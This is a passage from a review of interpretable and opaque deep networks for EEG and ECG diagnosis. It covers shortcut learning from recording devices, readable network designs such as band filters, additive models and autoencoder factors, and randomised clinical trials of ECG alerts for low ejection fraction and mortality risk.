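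| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Engineered: band powers, wave shape and entropy | 0.734 |
| BIOT | 0.677 |
| CBraMod | 0.669 |
| REVE | 0.568 |
| EEGMamba | 0.537 |
| LaBraM | 0.527 |

The dataset has no patient identifiers, so some patients with several recordings may have been in both the training and test sets. On 172 test recordings that the dataset's makers marked as free of overlap, the engineered features still outperformed REVE, 0.717 to 0.565. The lead was about five points larger when overlap was possible, so leakage may have helped the engineered features more.

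A units problem may also have lowered the networks' scores. Zare's pipeline left the Korean recordings in volts but rescaled the signals for all the other diagnostic tasks. A typical EEG voltage of 50 microvolts enters a network as 0.00005, which is probably far below the scale that some of the networks were designed for. Most of the engineered features, such as relative band power, don't depend on scale. Retraining the whole networks on the Korean recordings might also have improved their scores.

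Other controls replaced a network's pretrained weights with random ones. The last column of the next table gives the pretrained network's lead over the engineered features, with a 95% confidence interval where Zare calculated one.

| Task | Engineered features | Pretrained network | Same network, random weights | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or none | 0.739 | REVE, 0.793 | 0.691 | +5.4 (−0.4 to 11.2) |
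| Alzheimer's or healthy | 0.835 | BIOT, 0.836 | 0.835 | +0.1 (−6.2 to 6.3) |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 0.671 | REVE, 0.767 | 0.574 | +9.6 (−3.2 to 23.4) |
| Korean recordings | 0.734 | REVE, 0.570 | 0.667 | −16.4 |

On the Korean recordings, random weights scored 9 to 10 points higher than pretrained ones in each of three runs. The runs reused the same recordings, so they are not independent, and the units may have affected this result too. The Alzheimer's result is perhaps more informative, because the signals were rescaled and BIOT's pretraining made almost no difference.

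The seizure task provides the strongest evidence for the pretrained network. The recordings came from 23 children, and segments with and without seizures came from the same recordings, so the network is less likely to have relied on differences between recording sessions. REVE clearly outperformed the same network with random weights, and when Zare shuffled the labels, the AUROC fell to 0.50. But REVE's lead of 5.38 points over boosted trees on engineered features has a confidence interval from −0.36 to 11.22, so it could be zero. Rescaling each segment had also removed absolute amplitude, which an engineered feature could have used to detect seizures. However, REVE received wrong electrode positions for 12 of its 18 channels, which may have lowered its score.

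Zare trained a classifier on the networks' features to tell whether a recording came from the Korean dataset or from a dataset of 88 people, some with dementia and some cognitively healthy. The AUROC was 1.000 for all five networks, and about 0.5 after Zare shuffled the dataset labels. Differences in preprocessing would have made the datasets easier to tell apart, but the AUROC for REVE was still 0.999 after Zare limited both datasets to the same frequencies and rescaled every segment.

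Zare cautions that this shows only that the features reveal the dataset. Devices, electrode layouts, preprocessing, populations and diagnoses all differed between datasets at once, so the result does not identify a cause or explain the poor scores on the Korean recordings. It also does not prove that any diagnosis relied on dataset identity, because each diagnostic classifier was trained and tested within a single dataset, where knowing the dataset could not help separate the patients.

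### Testing whether a diagnosis relies on the device

*PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a direct test of whether a model relies on a shortcut. Suppose a hospital records 80% of its patients with a disease on device A, but only 20% of its healthy patients. A model that recognises only the device has an AUROC of 0.80. The test reweights the same recordings so that device A accounts for 20% of the diseased patients and 80% of the healthy ones. The AUROC of this model falls to 0.20, while a model that uses only the heart's activity should keep its score.

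Reweighting can also change the score for other reasons, so the researchers subtract the change in a control model, which they train as if device and diagnosis were unrelated:

excess vulnerability = (original − reversed AUROC of the model) − (original − reversed AUROC of the control)

They first tried this on EEGs in which they had deliberately linked the reference electrode to the diagnosis. Classifiers trained with this link lost 0.20 to 0.22 in AUROC when the link was reversed, and the controls were unaffected.

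They then tested classifiers built on ECG foundation models, using the device information in PTB-XL. The classifier built on ECGFounder relied on the device, and removing one direction from the learned features eliminated 91% of the excess vulnerability. For a pair of devices that had almost no association with the diagnosis, they found no reliance. The classifier built on a second model, CLEF-Small, also relied on the device, but the direction to be removed contained diagnostic information too, so removing it would have lowered AUROC by 0.039. "Device" is a loose label here, because clinics also used the devices in PTB-XL at different times and for different patients.

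The results support Zare's caution. On one EEG benchmark, the models whose features revealed the most about recording conditions also did worst under new conditions, but on PTB-XL the model whose features revealed the least did worst. How easily one can identify the recording device from a model's features is therefore a poor guide to whether a diagnosis depends on the device.

### How particular faults came to light

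Researchers used an explanation method to find a probable shortcut in a heartbeat classifier. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) describes a convolutional network that sorted heartbeats into five categories with 95.3% accuracy. For a typical normal beat, a heatmap over time highlighted the QRS complex, as a cardiologist would hope. But when the researchers converted the relevance scores from time to frequency, the most relevant component in 44.3% of test beats was frequency zero, which is the signal's average level. They concluded that the network had learned a shortcut. This is plausible but not certain, because layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method they used, can assign more relevance where the signal is larger, and a wide QRS complex also changes the average. Subtracting the average from every beat and running the network again would test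 this more directly.

Comparing hospitals can reveal a fault without any explanation of the model. *CRCC* (2026) describes a shortcut in detecting depression from EEGs recorded at several sites. At one site, the depressed patients' recordings differed so much from the rest of the data that they inflated a model's accuracy. The model was a small neural network that took engineered features as input, so using named features did not prevent the problem. *CRCC* gives more weight to another site with better-matched controls.

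Researchers can also rule out some suspected shortcuts without inspecting the network. In *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, they trained a random forest to predict heart attacks from only the ECG machine's location, software version and cart number. Its AUROC was 0.495, about chance, so these details offered no shortcut. The researchers also combined each network's predictions with the patient's age and sex, and networks pretrained to predict age or sex still did better than networks without pretraining. They took this to mean that age and sex were not shortcuts, but it shows only that the gain from pretraining goes beyond age and sex. A network could still use both.

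Language models may reduce the work such investigations take. In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) planted shortcuts in ECG networks by adding an artifact to 98% of the training ECGs with a heart attack and 2% of the others. The artifact was mains hum, a calibration pulse or a filter that removed fine detail. Adding or removing it flipped 75% to 91% of the networks' heart attack predictions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 each identified all three artifacts, and after they edited the networks' weights, at most 3% of the predictions still flipped. In a control case without an artifact, neither model reported one.

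The language models had a lot of help from the prompt, which stated that the network did worse at a second hospital, especially on heart attacks, and that relying on anything other than the heart was a defect. They could also run the network on recordings and on signals they designed. When Varam and colleagues gave them only the weights of small EEG networks, they could not work out what the networks did. The best model picked the right task out of six in 33% of cases, and it did almost as well on control networks with no real task. So the language models found the shortcuts by experimenting, but only after someone had noticed that the network was failing.

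### Checking confounds by name

When a feature has a name, researchers already know some of the other things that affect it. *Characterizing the electrophysiological abnormalities in visually reviewed normal EEGs* reports unusual alpha activity in epilepsy patients whose EEGs had looked normal to experts. Age and some medications also change the EEG spectrum, and the healthy comparison group was recorded on a different system. The researchers checked all three. The alpha difference was significant compared with the effects of ageing. Epilepsy patients also differed from patients recorded on the same system who had psychogenic seizures, which look like epileptic seizures but have a psychological cause. This was still true among patients taking anti-seizure medication. But the patients with psychogenic seizures also differed considerably from the healthy group, which the researchers attributed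 to the recording system. The recording system may therefore also explain some of the original difference between epilepsy patients and healthy people.

Researchers could make most of these comparisons with a network's output too. But if the output differed between recording systems, they would still have to find which part of the signal caused the difference. Medication is a realistic concern, since the network that Nahmias and colleagues tested could often distinguish patients taking Keppra from those taking no medication.

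A list of features also rules out some shortcuts in advance. Zare's engineered band powers stop at 45 Hz, so mains hum at 50 or 60 Hz can hardly affect them. The networks received frequencies up to 70 Hz, and in two tasks no filter was used against the hum. A calibration pulse at the start of an ECG recording would not affect a pipeline that measures only the PR interval and the QRS duration, unless its software mistook the pulse for a heartbeat. A filter that removes fine detail could still affect this pipeline by blurring the edges of the QRS complex and changing its measured width. An engineer could check for this by measuring the same heartbeats with and without the filter.

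## Networks designed to keep their features readable

A hand-engineered pipeline is easier to check for shortcuts because its features are known, and some researchers build networks that offer part of this advantage. They make the first layer readable, have the network produce quantities with clinical names before its prediction, or compress each heartbeat into a few numbers from which a program can redraw it. Such networks can come close to end-to-end networks in accuracy, but most of those that do still have a step between the signal and the prediction that nobody can follow.

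### Filters that a person can inspect

EEGNet, the lightweight network that Nahmias and colleagues tested, begins with two readable steps. It applies filters over time to each electrode separately, then forms weighted sums of the electrodes, with separate weights for each time filter. Nothing nonlinear happens in between, so each output is

y(t) = Σ_c a_c (w ∗ x_c)(t)

where x_c is the signal at electrode c, w is the time filter and a_c is the electrode's weight. A Fourier transform of w shows which frequencies the filter lets through, and the weights form a map of the scalp. A clinician might read one output as 10 Hz activity, mostly from the back of the head.

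The rest of EEGNet is as opaque as any other convolutional network. The scalp map also has to be interpreted carefully, because an electrode can get a large weight just for cancelling noise, as Haufe and colleagues showed. Making the early layers readable doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. On the Temple recordings, EEGNet was about one point less accurate than the four-layer network.

Some networks allow only band-pass filters in their first layer. Training sets the lower and upper limits of each filter's band, so every filter can be identified by the frequencies it passes. In *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures*, Ellis, Lapera Sancho and colleagues (2024) object that this limits which features a network can find, and finding new features is the main reason for using the raw signal.

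They instead let training choose the filters freely but made them half a second long, which is enough to plot a filter's spectrum in steps of 2 Hz. Their simpler network applies the same 20 filters to each of 19 electrodes, condenses each electrode's 30 seconds into one number and adds up the results:

score = b + Σ_c v_c g(x_c)

A clinician can see how much each electrode contributed to the score, but the function g remains opaque because it combines the 20 filters through nonlinear steps. Unlike an ordinary network, this one cannot directly measure a delay between two electrodes, because g processes only one electrode at a time.

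Ellis and colleagues trained this network to tell 30 people with depression from 28 healthy people, using 50 different subject-wise splits. Its average accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary convolutional network with more than 40 times as many trained parameters. A similar design with a nonlinear final step reached 83.2%. The two readable networks were therefore about five points less accurate, although each test set contained only about six people and the accuracies varied by nine or ten points between splits. Removing any one electrode hardly affected the readable networks, whereas losing the electrode at the top of the head could reduce the ordinary network's accuracy by a quarter.

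The readable filters gave only modest evidence about depression. Ellis and colleagues sorted all 1,000 filters from the 50 training runs of each design into three groups by their spectra. One group responded mainly to beta activity and tended to be more active in patients. But the difference was significant in only 26% to 36% of the runs, even at the electrodes where it was clearest. Their tests also treated heavily overlapping segments as independent, so these percentages may be too high.

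A more consistent difference was that the filtered signals from different electrodes were more strongly correlated in patients. For some pairs of electrodes, this held in more than 80% of the runs. However, both networks average each electrode's activity over time before the final classification, which removes these correlations, so they can't explain the networks' predictions, even though they may be a real feature of the patients.

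### Using a network to find features for a regression

Lancia and Spitoni (2024), in *Constructing Interpretable Prediction Models with 1D DNNs*, used a network to suggest features and a logistic regression to make the predictions. They trained convolutional networks on half of a set of 45,152 ECGs, each from a different patient, to detect atrial fibrillation, heart attacks or sinus bradycardia, a regular but slow rhythm. They then ran each network's layers backwards to reconstruct the ECGs, and treated the best-reconstructed stretches as the most important. They clustered these stretches into 32 typical shapes per task, each one or two seconds long.

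Each shape K defines a feature of an ECG X:

d = minₜ Σᵢ |X(t + i) − K(i)|

The program slides the shape along the ECG and records the distance d at the best match, so a small d means the ECG contains a very similar shape. Anyone can compute d without the network. Its meaning doesn't depend on whether the reconstructions faithfully showed what the network used, because they only supplied the shapes.

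The most influential shape for atrial fibrillation was a heartbeat without a P wave, as a cardiologist would expect. For bradycardia, it was a single normal beat in two seconds. The shape for heart attacks was much harder to interpret. It included three or four downward peaks in a row, which the researchers thought might be an artifact.

Unfortunately, the logistic regression doesn't use the 32 distances directly. To make the classes easier to separate, Lancia and Spitoni first transformed the distances with kernel principal component analysis. Apart from a centring step, each new component has the form

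component = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖d − dᵢ‖²)

where d is now the patient's whole list of distances, dᵢ is the list for training ECG i, and the sum runs over the training ECGs. A weight in the regression therefore belongs to a mixture of similarities to thousands of other ECGs, and the researchers had to use correlations to work out which shapes lay behind it. Someone could read the regression's table of weights and still not know how the prediction depends on the P wave.

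To compare accuracy, the researchers multiplied three measures into a single score, with 1 being perfect. On atrial fibrillation, the regression scored 0.74 and the network 0.82. The researchers give the loss as 2.8%, but it is about 10% by these scores. On heart attacks, the regression scored 0.93 and the network 0.99, although the collection contained only 120 ECGs with a heart attack, which the researchers supplemented with synthetic ones. The regression did better on bradycardia, scoring 0.97 to the network's 0.83, but this is a weak test of either model because bradycardia is defined by a slow heart rate, which a program could detect by counting beats.

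### Adding up the risks of named findings

In a concept bottleneck model, a network first estimates quantities that people have chosen, and the final prediction uses only those. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model*, built a model much like this. Structural heart disease affects the valves, muscle or chambers of the heart, and doctors normally diagnose it with ultrasound. The researchers took ST-MEM, an ECG foundation model, and trained it on PTB-XL to estimate the probability of 71 ordinary ECG findings, such as atrial fibrillation or an old heart attack. A generalized additive model then combines these probabilities:

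log(p / (1 − p)) = ν + γ · z + Σⱼ fⱼ(cⱼ)

Here p is the probability of structural heart disease and cⱼ is the estimated probability of finding j. The vector z contains age, sex and five standard measurements, such as heart rate and QRS duration, and γ contains their weights. Each fⱼ is a smooth curve learned from the data, where a logistic regression would use a straight line. No term combines two findings, so a clinician can plot each curve and split a patient's score exactly into 78 contributions and a constant.

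The researchers trained the model on 72,475 ECGs from Columbia University's hospital in New York and tested it on 5,442 other patients. They compared it with the Columbia mini model, an end-to-end network that another group had released.

| Model | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on age, sex and five measurements | 0.748 | 0.736 to 0.760 |
| Logistic regression with the 71 findings added | 0.808 | 0.796 to 0.819 |
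| Columbia mini model | 0.820 | 0.809 to 0.831 |
| Additive model | 0.828 | 0.817 to 0.838 |

The additive model reached 0.821 with 30% of the training ECGs. Its 0.008 lead over the end-to-end network could be due to chance, but the readable final step did not appear to reduce accuracy.

The two models differ in more than their final steps, so this comparison doesn't show that the additive step preserves performance. ST-MEM had been trained on other collections of ECGs before it was given any from Columbia, and this may have made up for a loss from the additive step. The comparison also leaves out a larger network that the Columbia group had trained on more than a million ECGs paired with ultrasound results. If someone retrained ST-MEM end to end on the same Columbia ECGs, any lead it had over 0.828 would be a fair estimate of the performance lost to the additive step.

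### What a clinical name can hide

A critic could say that the additive model only moves the opacity to an earlier step. Nobody can follow how ST-MEM computes a 90% probability of atrial fibrillation, any more than they can follow an end-to-end network.

Readable features can still help even if the network that estimates them is opaque. A cardiologist doesn't need to know how a program finds the edges of a QRS complex to trust its measurement, because they can check the width on the trace. They can check a network's estimate of atrial fibrillation in the same way. Structural heart disease is often invisible on an ECG, so they can't use the trace to check an end-to-end network's prediction of it. The features do have to be checked where the model will be used, though. Zhou and colleagues report that ST-MEM recognised the 71 findings in PTB-XL with an AUROC of 0.945, but they don't report how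 well it recognised them in the Columbia ECGs.

The more serious problem is that a probability can carry information its name doesn't suggest. Suppose two patients have estimated probabilities of left ventricular hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle) of 0.01 and 0.03. A cardiologist would say that neither has it. But if patients with structural heart disease tend to get values near 0.03 for some unrelated reason, the curve could rise steeply between the two values. The second patient's table might then show "left ventricular hypertrophy: +0.3" although the patient doesn't have hypertrophy and the 0.03 estimate is reasonable. Checking the trace for hypertrophy would not reveal anything wrong.

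The additive model can distinguish between tiny probabilities that a clinician would treat as the same. Zhou and colleagues placed the points where a curve can change shape so that equal numbers of ECGs lie between them. For a rare finding, nearly all the estimated probabilities are close to zero, so nearly all of these points are too. Using curves instead of straight lines raised the AUROC from 0.808 to 0.828, and some of that gain may come from distinctions between these tiny probabilities.

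The hidden information could be about the heart, such as an early change that doesn't yet meet the criteria for hypertrophy, but it could also be a shortcut. Mussabayeva and colleagues tested classifiers built on two other ECG foundation models and found that both relied on the recording device in PTB-XL, the dataset also used to train ST-MEM on its 71 findings.

One could test for hidden information by rounding every probability to yes or no and retraining the additive model. If the AUROC stayed near 0.828, the names would adequately describe what the model uses. A large drop would be harder to interpret, because rounding also removes legitimate differences of degree, such as mild versus severe hypertrophy. Replacing the network's estimates with cardiologists' gradings would keep those differences.

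### Factors that can be drawn as heartbeats

Another design avoids names and explains each learned feature with a picture. A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses a heartbeat into a few numbers called factors, and a decoder, which redraws the heartbeat from them. Training keeps this loss small:

loss = difference between original and redrawn heartbeat + β × information stored in the factors

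The second term penalizes the network for every factor it uses, which encourages it to leave unnecessary factors empty and keep the others independent. The training does not use diagnoses. To see what a factor means, a researcher sets all the factors to zero, which produces an average heartbeat, then changes one factor and observes how the generated heartbeat changes. In *Interpretable Feature Generation in ECG Using a Variational Autoencoder*, Kuznetsov, Moskalenko and colleagues (2021) obtained 25 features this way and could interpret many of them.

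*Improving explainability of deep neural network-based electrocardiogram interpretation using variational auto-encoders*, by van de Leur, Bos and colleagues, describes FactorECG, a larger version trained on 1.1 million ECGs. Only 21 of its 32 factors hold useful information. One closely tracks heart rate (correlation 0.96). Other familiar measurements are less neatly separated. The factor closest to the PR interval has a correlation of 0.62 with it, and no single factor has an absolute correlation above about 0.5 with QRS duration.

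The researchers compared end-to-end networks with models that used these factors on three tasks. For ordinary ECG diagnoses, the factor-based models had an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.96 for the end-to-end networks. The figures were 0.90 against 0.91 for a weakly pumping heart and 0.76 against 0.75 for death within a year. The drawings also showed that the model used ST elevation as one sign of a weakly pumping heart, probably because some of the hospital's patients were having heart attacks. Such patients would be rare in a screening programme for the general public, so the model might do worse there.

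Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) found a much larger loss of performance in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*. They trained an autoencoder with 80 useful factors on more than three million ECGs, then made the models readable one step at a time. A median heartbeat is a typical beat computed by aligning all the beats in a recording. SCAN is a network that links factors and outcomes in both directions, so it can also draw how the typical heartbeat changes with age or risk.

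| Model | Input | Age (average error in years) | Sex (AUROC) | Death within five years (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | Whole recording | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Deep network | Median heartbeat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Deep network | Median heartbeat redrawn from the factors | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Small network | Factors | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear model | Factors | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
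| SCAN | Factors | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Using one typical beat to predict death lowers performance by 0.03 because it discards the rhythm. Compressing that beat lowers performance by another 0.03. Replacing the small network with a linear model, the step that makes the calculation readable, lowers it by 0.05.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Van de Leur and colleagues gave their end-to-end networks only median heartbeats, so their comparison doesn't show how much performance is lost by discarding the rhythm. To detect weak hearts and predict death, they fed the factors into boosted trees and explained the trees with SHAP. The trees avoid the loss from a linear model, but nobody can follow them, so they again need a post-hoc explanation. The study used logistic regression only for the ordinary diagnoses, where the loss was 0.02. That result is the best evidence that drawable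 factors and a readable final model can work together, but it concerns patterns that cardiologists already recognise on the trace.

Patlatzoglou and colleagues blame the linear model's losses on factors that still mix several things. Another possible explanation is that risk rises at both ends of a factor's range, as it could with very slow and very fast heart rates. A straight line can't fit that pattern even if the factor represents only one thing. Fitting the additive model's curves to the 80 factors would help decide between these explanations, and might recover some accuracy while keeping the calculation readable.

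Some of the lost accuracy may not be worth recovering, because the autoencoder tends to drop faint, fast details, including traces of muscle activity, which Patlatzoglou and colleagues note could be shortcuts. A network trained on redrawn heartbeats did about as well on the originals, but one trained on the originals did considerably worse on redrawn heartbeats.

Unlike a clinical name, a drawing shows every change that the decoder makes when a factor changes. But it doesn't show what in a particular patient's ECG led the encoder to give that factor a high value. A clinician can partly check this by comparing the redrawn heartbeat with the original. In FactorECG, the correlation between the two averaged 0.90 overall, but it was lowest for some of the most urgent cases, averaging 0.62 to 0.70 for suspected heart attacks with ST elevation and for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast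 rhythm.

Researchers can also use the factors without a prediction model. Standard measurements such as the PR interval can miss subtle information, so Yeung, van de Leur and colleagues (2025), in *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes*, extracted 32 factors from the ECGs of 41,927 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants* describes a similar approach to finding genes that influence the ECG. If a gene variant is associated with a factor, researchers can draw the associated change in the heartbeat and look for it directly in the recordings. They can then define a formula for the change, as with the slow forehead signals that the Freiburg group found in EEGs, and no longer need the network.

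### Engineered and learned features side by side

Researchers can add learned features to ones that are already readable, rather than making the learned features themselves readable. *ECG Latent Feature Extraction with Autoencoders for Downstream Prediction Tasks* (2025) reports that boosted trees using both an autoencoder's features and standard ECG measurements predicted a weakly pumping heart with an AUROC of 0.901, compared with 0.909 for a convolutional network.

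*ECGomics*, an open platform by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), combines three kinds of features. It computes engineered features, such as wave durations and heart rate variability, which a clinician can check against the recording. It uses networks to add named estimates, such as the heart's apparent age. It also includes the internal activity of ECGFounder, a foundation model, as a long list of unnamed numbers. XGBoost then makes predictions from the engineered features and the unnamed numbers.

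Zhang and colleagues rate this approach as about as accurate as deep learning and much easier to interpret, but the earlier studies they cite as support don't compare the approach with an end-to-end network on the same patients. One study used a model to predict whether atrial fibrillation would return in 201 patients after treatment, with an AUROC of 0.872, and compared it with clinical risk scores. Another model detected severe narrowing of the coronary arteries among 392 patients with apparently normal ECGs, with a sensitivity of 0.848, compared with 0.545 for standard ECG interpretation.

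Adding unnamed features can also make the named ones harder to interpret. If one of ECGFounder's features nearly duplicates QRS duration, the trees may use the duplicate instead, making QRS duration seem unimportant. Similarly, a regression can give no weight to one of two electrodes that record the same delta power. Training the same trees on the engineered features alone would show how important QRS duration is and how much of the accuracy depends on the unnamed features.

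## Clinical trials of deep networks and studies of clinicians

In randomised trials, doctors who received alerts from opaque ECG networks diagnosed weak hearts in more patients than doctors who did not, and in one trial fewer of their patients died. The alerts identified high-risk patients but gave little or no explanation. Many clinicians say they would accept this from an accurate system. Experiments so far provide little evidence that explanations help clinicians notice a network's mistakes.

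### Alerts for a weak heart pump

The ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. A low value (50% or less in most of these trials) is treatable but often goes unnoticed because many people have no symptoms at first. Doctors confirm it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, which costs too much to give to everyone. A network that detects a low ejection fraction from an ordinary ECG could help them decide whom to scan.

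Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, tested such a network at 45 US clinics and hospitals. They randomised 120 primary care teams, so 181 clinicians received the network's results and 177 worked as usual. The 22,641 patients had ECGs as part of routine care. Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, report that 2.1% of patients whose clinicians received the results were newly diagnosed with low ejection fraction, compared with 1.6% under usual care.

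Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, describe what the clinicians saw. Clinicians received an email about a positive result, which suggested considering an echocardiogram. Those who neither ordered an echocardiogram nor gave a reason for declining got further emails, so the trial tested the network together with a system of reminders. A report in the patient's record gave the result, a brief, general description of the algorithm and a phone number for questions. Barry and colleagues mention nothing that explained an individual patient's result.

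Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested a different network on 13,631 inpatients under the care of non-cardiologists at a Taiwanese hospital. They used medical record numbers to randomise patients to an alert group or usual care. When the network flagged someone in the alert group, the doctor saw an on-screen warning of high risk. Within 30 days, doctors had newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the usual-care group. The same doctor could have patients in both groups, so experience with the alerts may have changed how doctors treated their usual-care patients too. If so, the trial would underestimate the effect of the alerts.

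The alerts seem to have worked differently in the two trials. This table covers only the patients whom the networks flagged:

| | US, usual care | US, alert | Taiwan, usual care | Taiwan, alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an echocardiogram | 38.1% | 49.6% | 42.5% | 36.7% |
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction | 14.5% | 19.5% | 8.9% | 13.0% |
| Diagnoses per 100 echocardiograms | 38 | 39 | 20 | 34 |

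In the US trial, doctors who received alerts scanned more of the flagged patients, and each scan was about as likely to find a problem as it was without alerts. In the Taiwanese trial, doctors who received alerts scanned slightly fewer flagged patients and found more problems. Every patient in the table was above the network's threshold, so the flag alone can't explain this result. Doctors in the alert group consulted cardiologists for 29.3% of flagged patients, compared with 23.5% under usual care, and the cardiologists may have been better at choosing whom to scan. This explanation is tentative because Tsai and colleagues added the consultation analysis after looking at the data.

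The US scan rates come from Hadida Barzilai and colleagues, who do not say that the rates cover only flagged patients. The rates almost certainly do, because Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, pooled the two trials and found that overall scan rates barely differed between alerts and usual care.

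Ahmed and colleagues also pooled the diagnoses and added a third trial of 1,195 pregnant or recently pregnant women in Nigeria. Screening with a network raised the number of new diagnoses by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or about one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened.

To combine the trials, they had to allow for the fact that Yao and colleagues randomised teams. Patients of the same team share doctors and habits, so they provide less information than the same number of independent patients. The usual correction divides the sample by

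design effect = 1 + (average cluster size − 1) × intracluster correlation

where the last term measures how alike patients in a cluster are. With 503 patients per cluster and a correlation of 0.0017, the design effect is 1.85, and the 22,641 patients count as about 12,200. Ahmed and colleagues treated the 45 sites as the clusters, although Yao and colleagues randomised 120 teams. With about 189 patients per team, the design effect would be only 1.32, so the confidence interval is probably somewhat too wide.

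The Nigerian trial is weaker evidence than it seems, because the extra echocardiograms in its screening group could alone have produced extra diagnoses. Every woman in that group had an echocardiogram, while women in the other group had one only if a doctor ordered it.

Ahmed and colleagues call the evidence on diagnoses highly certain in their text but rate its certainty as low in their table. One reason for the low rating is that doctors knew who had received an alert, but this is a weak objection because an alert can only work if doctors know about it. The other reason, that the trials differed in methods and follow-up, is fair, although both large trials found similar increases in diagnoses.

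### From diagnoses to deaths

More diagnoses do not necessarily mean better health. In the Taiwanese inpatient trial, 4.3% of the alert group and 4.5% of the usual-care group died within 30 days. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast deaths occur in two groups, was 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17), so there was no sign that the alerts reduced deaths.

The trial could hardly have detected a reduction in deaths. The alerts added about 27 diagnoses among 6,840 patients, while about 300 people died in each group. Even if prompt treatment had saved one in ten of the newly diagnosed patients within the month, it would have prevented only about three deaths. A fair test would need much longer follow-up, since the purpose of early treatment is to keep heart failure from developing or getting worse.

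Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested whether alerts can prevent deaths. Their network uses the ECG to estimate a patient's risk of dying. They randomised 15,965 patients of 39 physicians in Taiwan. Physicians received a report for each patient in the alert group, and warning messages if the patient's risk score was above the 95th percentile of an earlier reference population. About 10% of emergency patients and inpatients exceeded this cutoff.

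Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group died, a hazard ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99). That is about one fewer death per 140 patients. Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, writes that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had mortality as its main outcome.

The confidence interval only just excludes no effect. However, the benefit was mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90), as one would expect if the alerts caused it. Among these patients, 0.2% of the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% of the control group. This is the most striking result, but it is less reliable because it probably rests on one or two deaths in the alert group and fewer than 20 in the control group.

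Lin, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how the alerts saved lives. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care. In the control group, high-risk patients were also more likely to die of sepsis and cancer, so the network seems to detect serious illness in general as well as heart disease. Of the patient characteristics examined, age, heart rate and an early warning score that hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients correlated most strongly with the network's score. The alerts may therefore have worked mainly by prompting physicians to reassess very ill patients, which they could do without knowing what the network had detected.

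The trial researchers' institution licensed the algorithm to a computer manufacturer, and several of the researchers may profit from its use outside Taiwan's military hospitals. Some members of Yao's group also stood to benefit financially from their own network.

Deep networks may also speed up treatment. *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* (Schots, Pizarro and colleagues, 2025) describes ARISE, a trial of a network that alerts doctors to heart attacks with ST elevation. Of 43,234 patients, 145 had such a heart attack. The time from arrival to reopening the blocked artery was 82 minutes with alerts and 96 without. The network's opacity matters little here because a cardiologist can check a raised ST segment on the trace within seconds.

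In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine studies of AI systems in live use, including three with ECG networks. They conclude that such systems reliably improve how care is delivered, but that evidence of benefit to patients is still limited. They also think that the benefit depends as much on who receives an alert and acts on it as on how well the model separates high-risk patients from others.

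### What a comparison with usual care leaves open

All of these trials compared alerts with usual care, not a deep network with a hand-engineered pipeline. They therefore show that opaque networks can be useful, but not that the opacity was necessary. In the study by van de Leur and colleagues, a model built on heartbeat factors that can be drawn detected a weakly pumping heart almost as well as an end-to-end network. Alerts from such a model might have led to about as many diagnoses in these trials.

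The mortality result might not require an ECG network either. Taj and colleagues reviewed a study of a risk model in 19 US hospitals. The model used data from patients' electronic records, and remote nurses reviewed its scores. Deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower than in hospitals that had not yet introduced the system, about the same relative reduction as in the Taiwanese trial. But the hospitals were not randomised, and the nurses may have contributed as much as the model.

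The next trial, Mayo Clinic's *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study Of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software*, again compares a network for low ejection fraction with usual care, so it will not show how much the learned features add to simpler measurements. A third group, whose doctors received alerts based on age, heart rate and QRS duration, would show this. Adding it would cost little, because ECG machines already measure heart rate and QRS duration.

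The trials also did not compare alerts with and without explanations. They show that doctors can do better with an unexplained alert than with no alert, but a good explanation might have improved the results further. It might also have made no difference, because an echocardiogram reveals a false alarm about the ejection fraction whatever caused it.

No such check follows when a network does not flag a patient. The network in the inpatient trial had missed more than a quarter of low ejection fractions in earlier testing, and doctors might take the absence of an alert as reassurance. Tsai and colleagues found no drop in diagnoses among unflagged patients compared with usual care. The hazard ratio was 1.21, but the confidence interval ran from 0.67 to 2.16, so they could not rule out that doctors in the alert group missed a third of the cases they would otherwise have found.

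### What clinicians say they want

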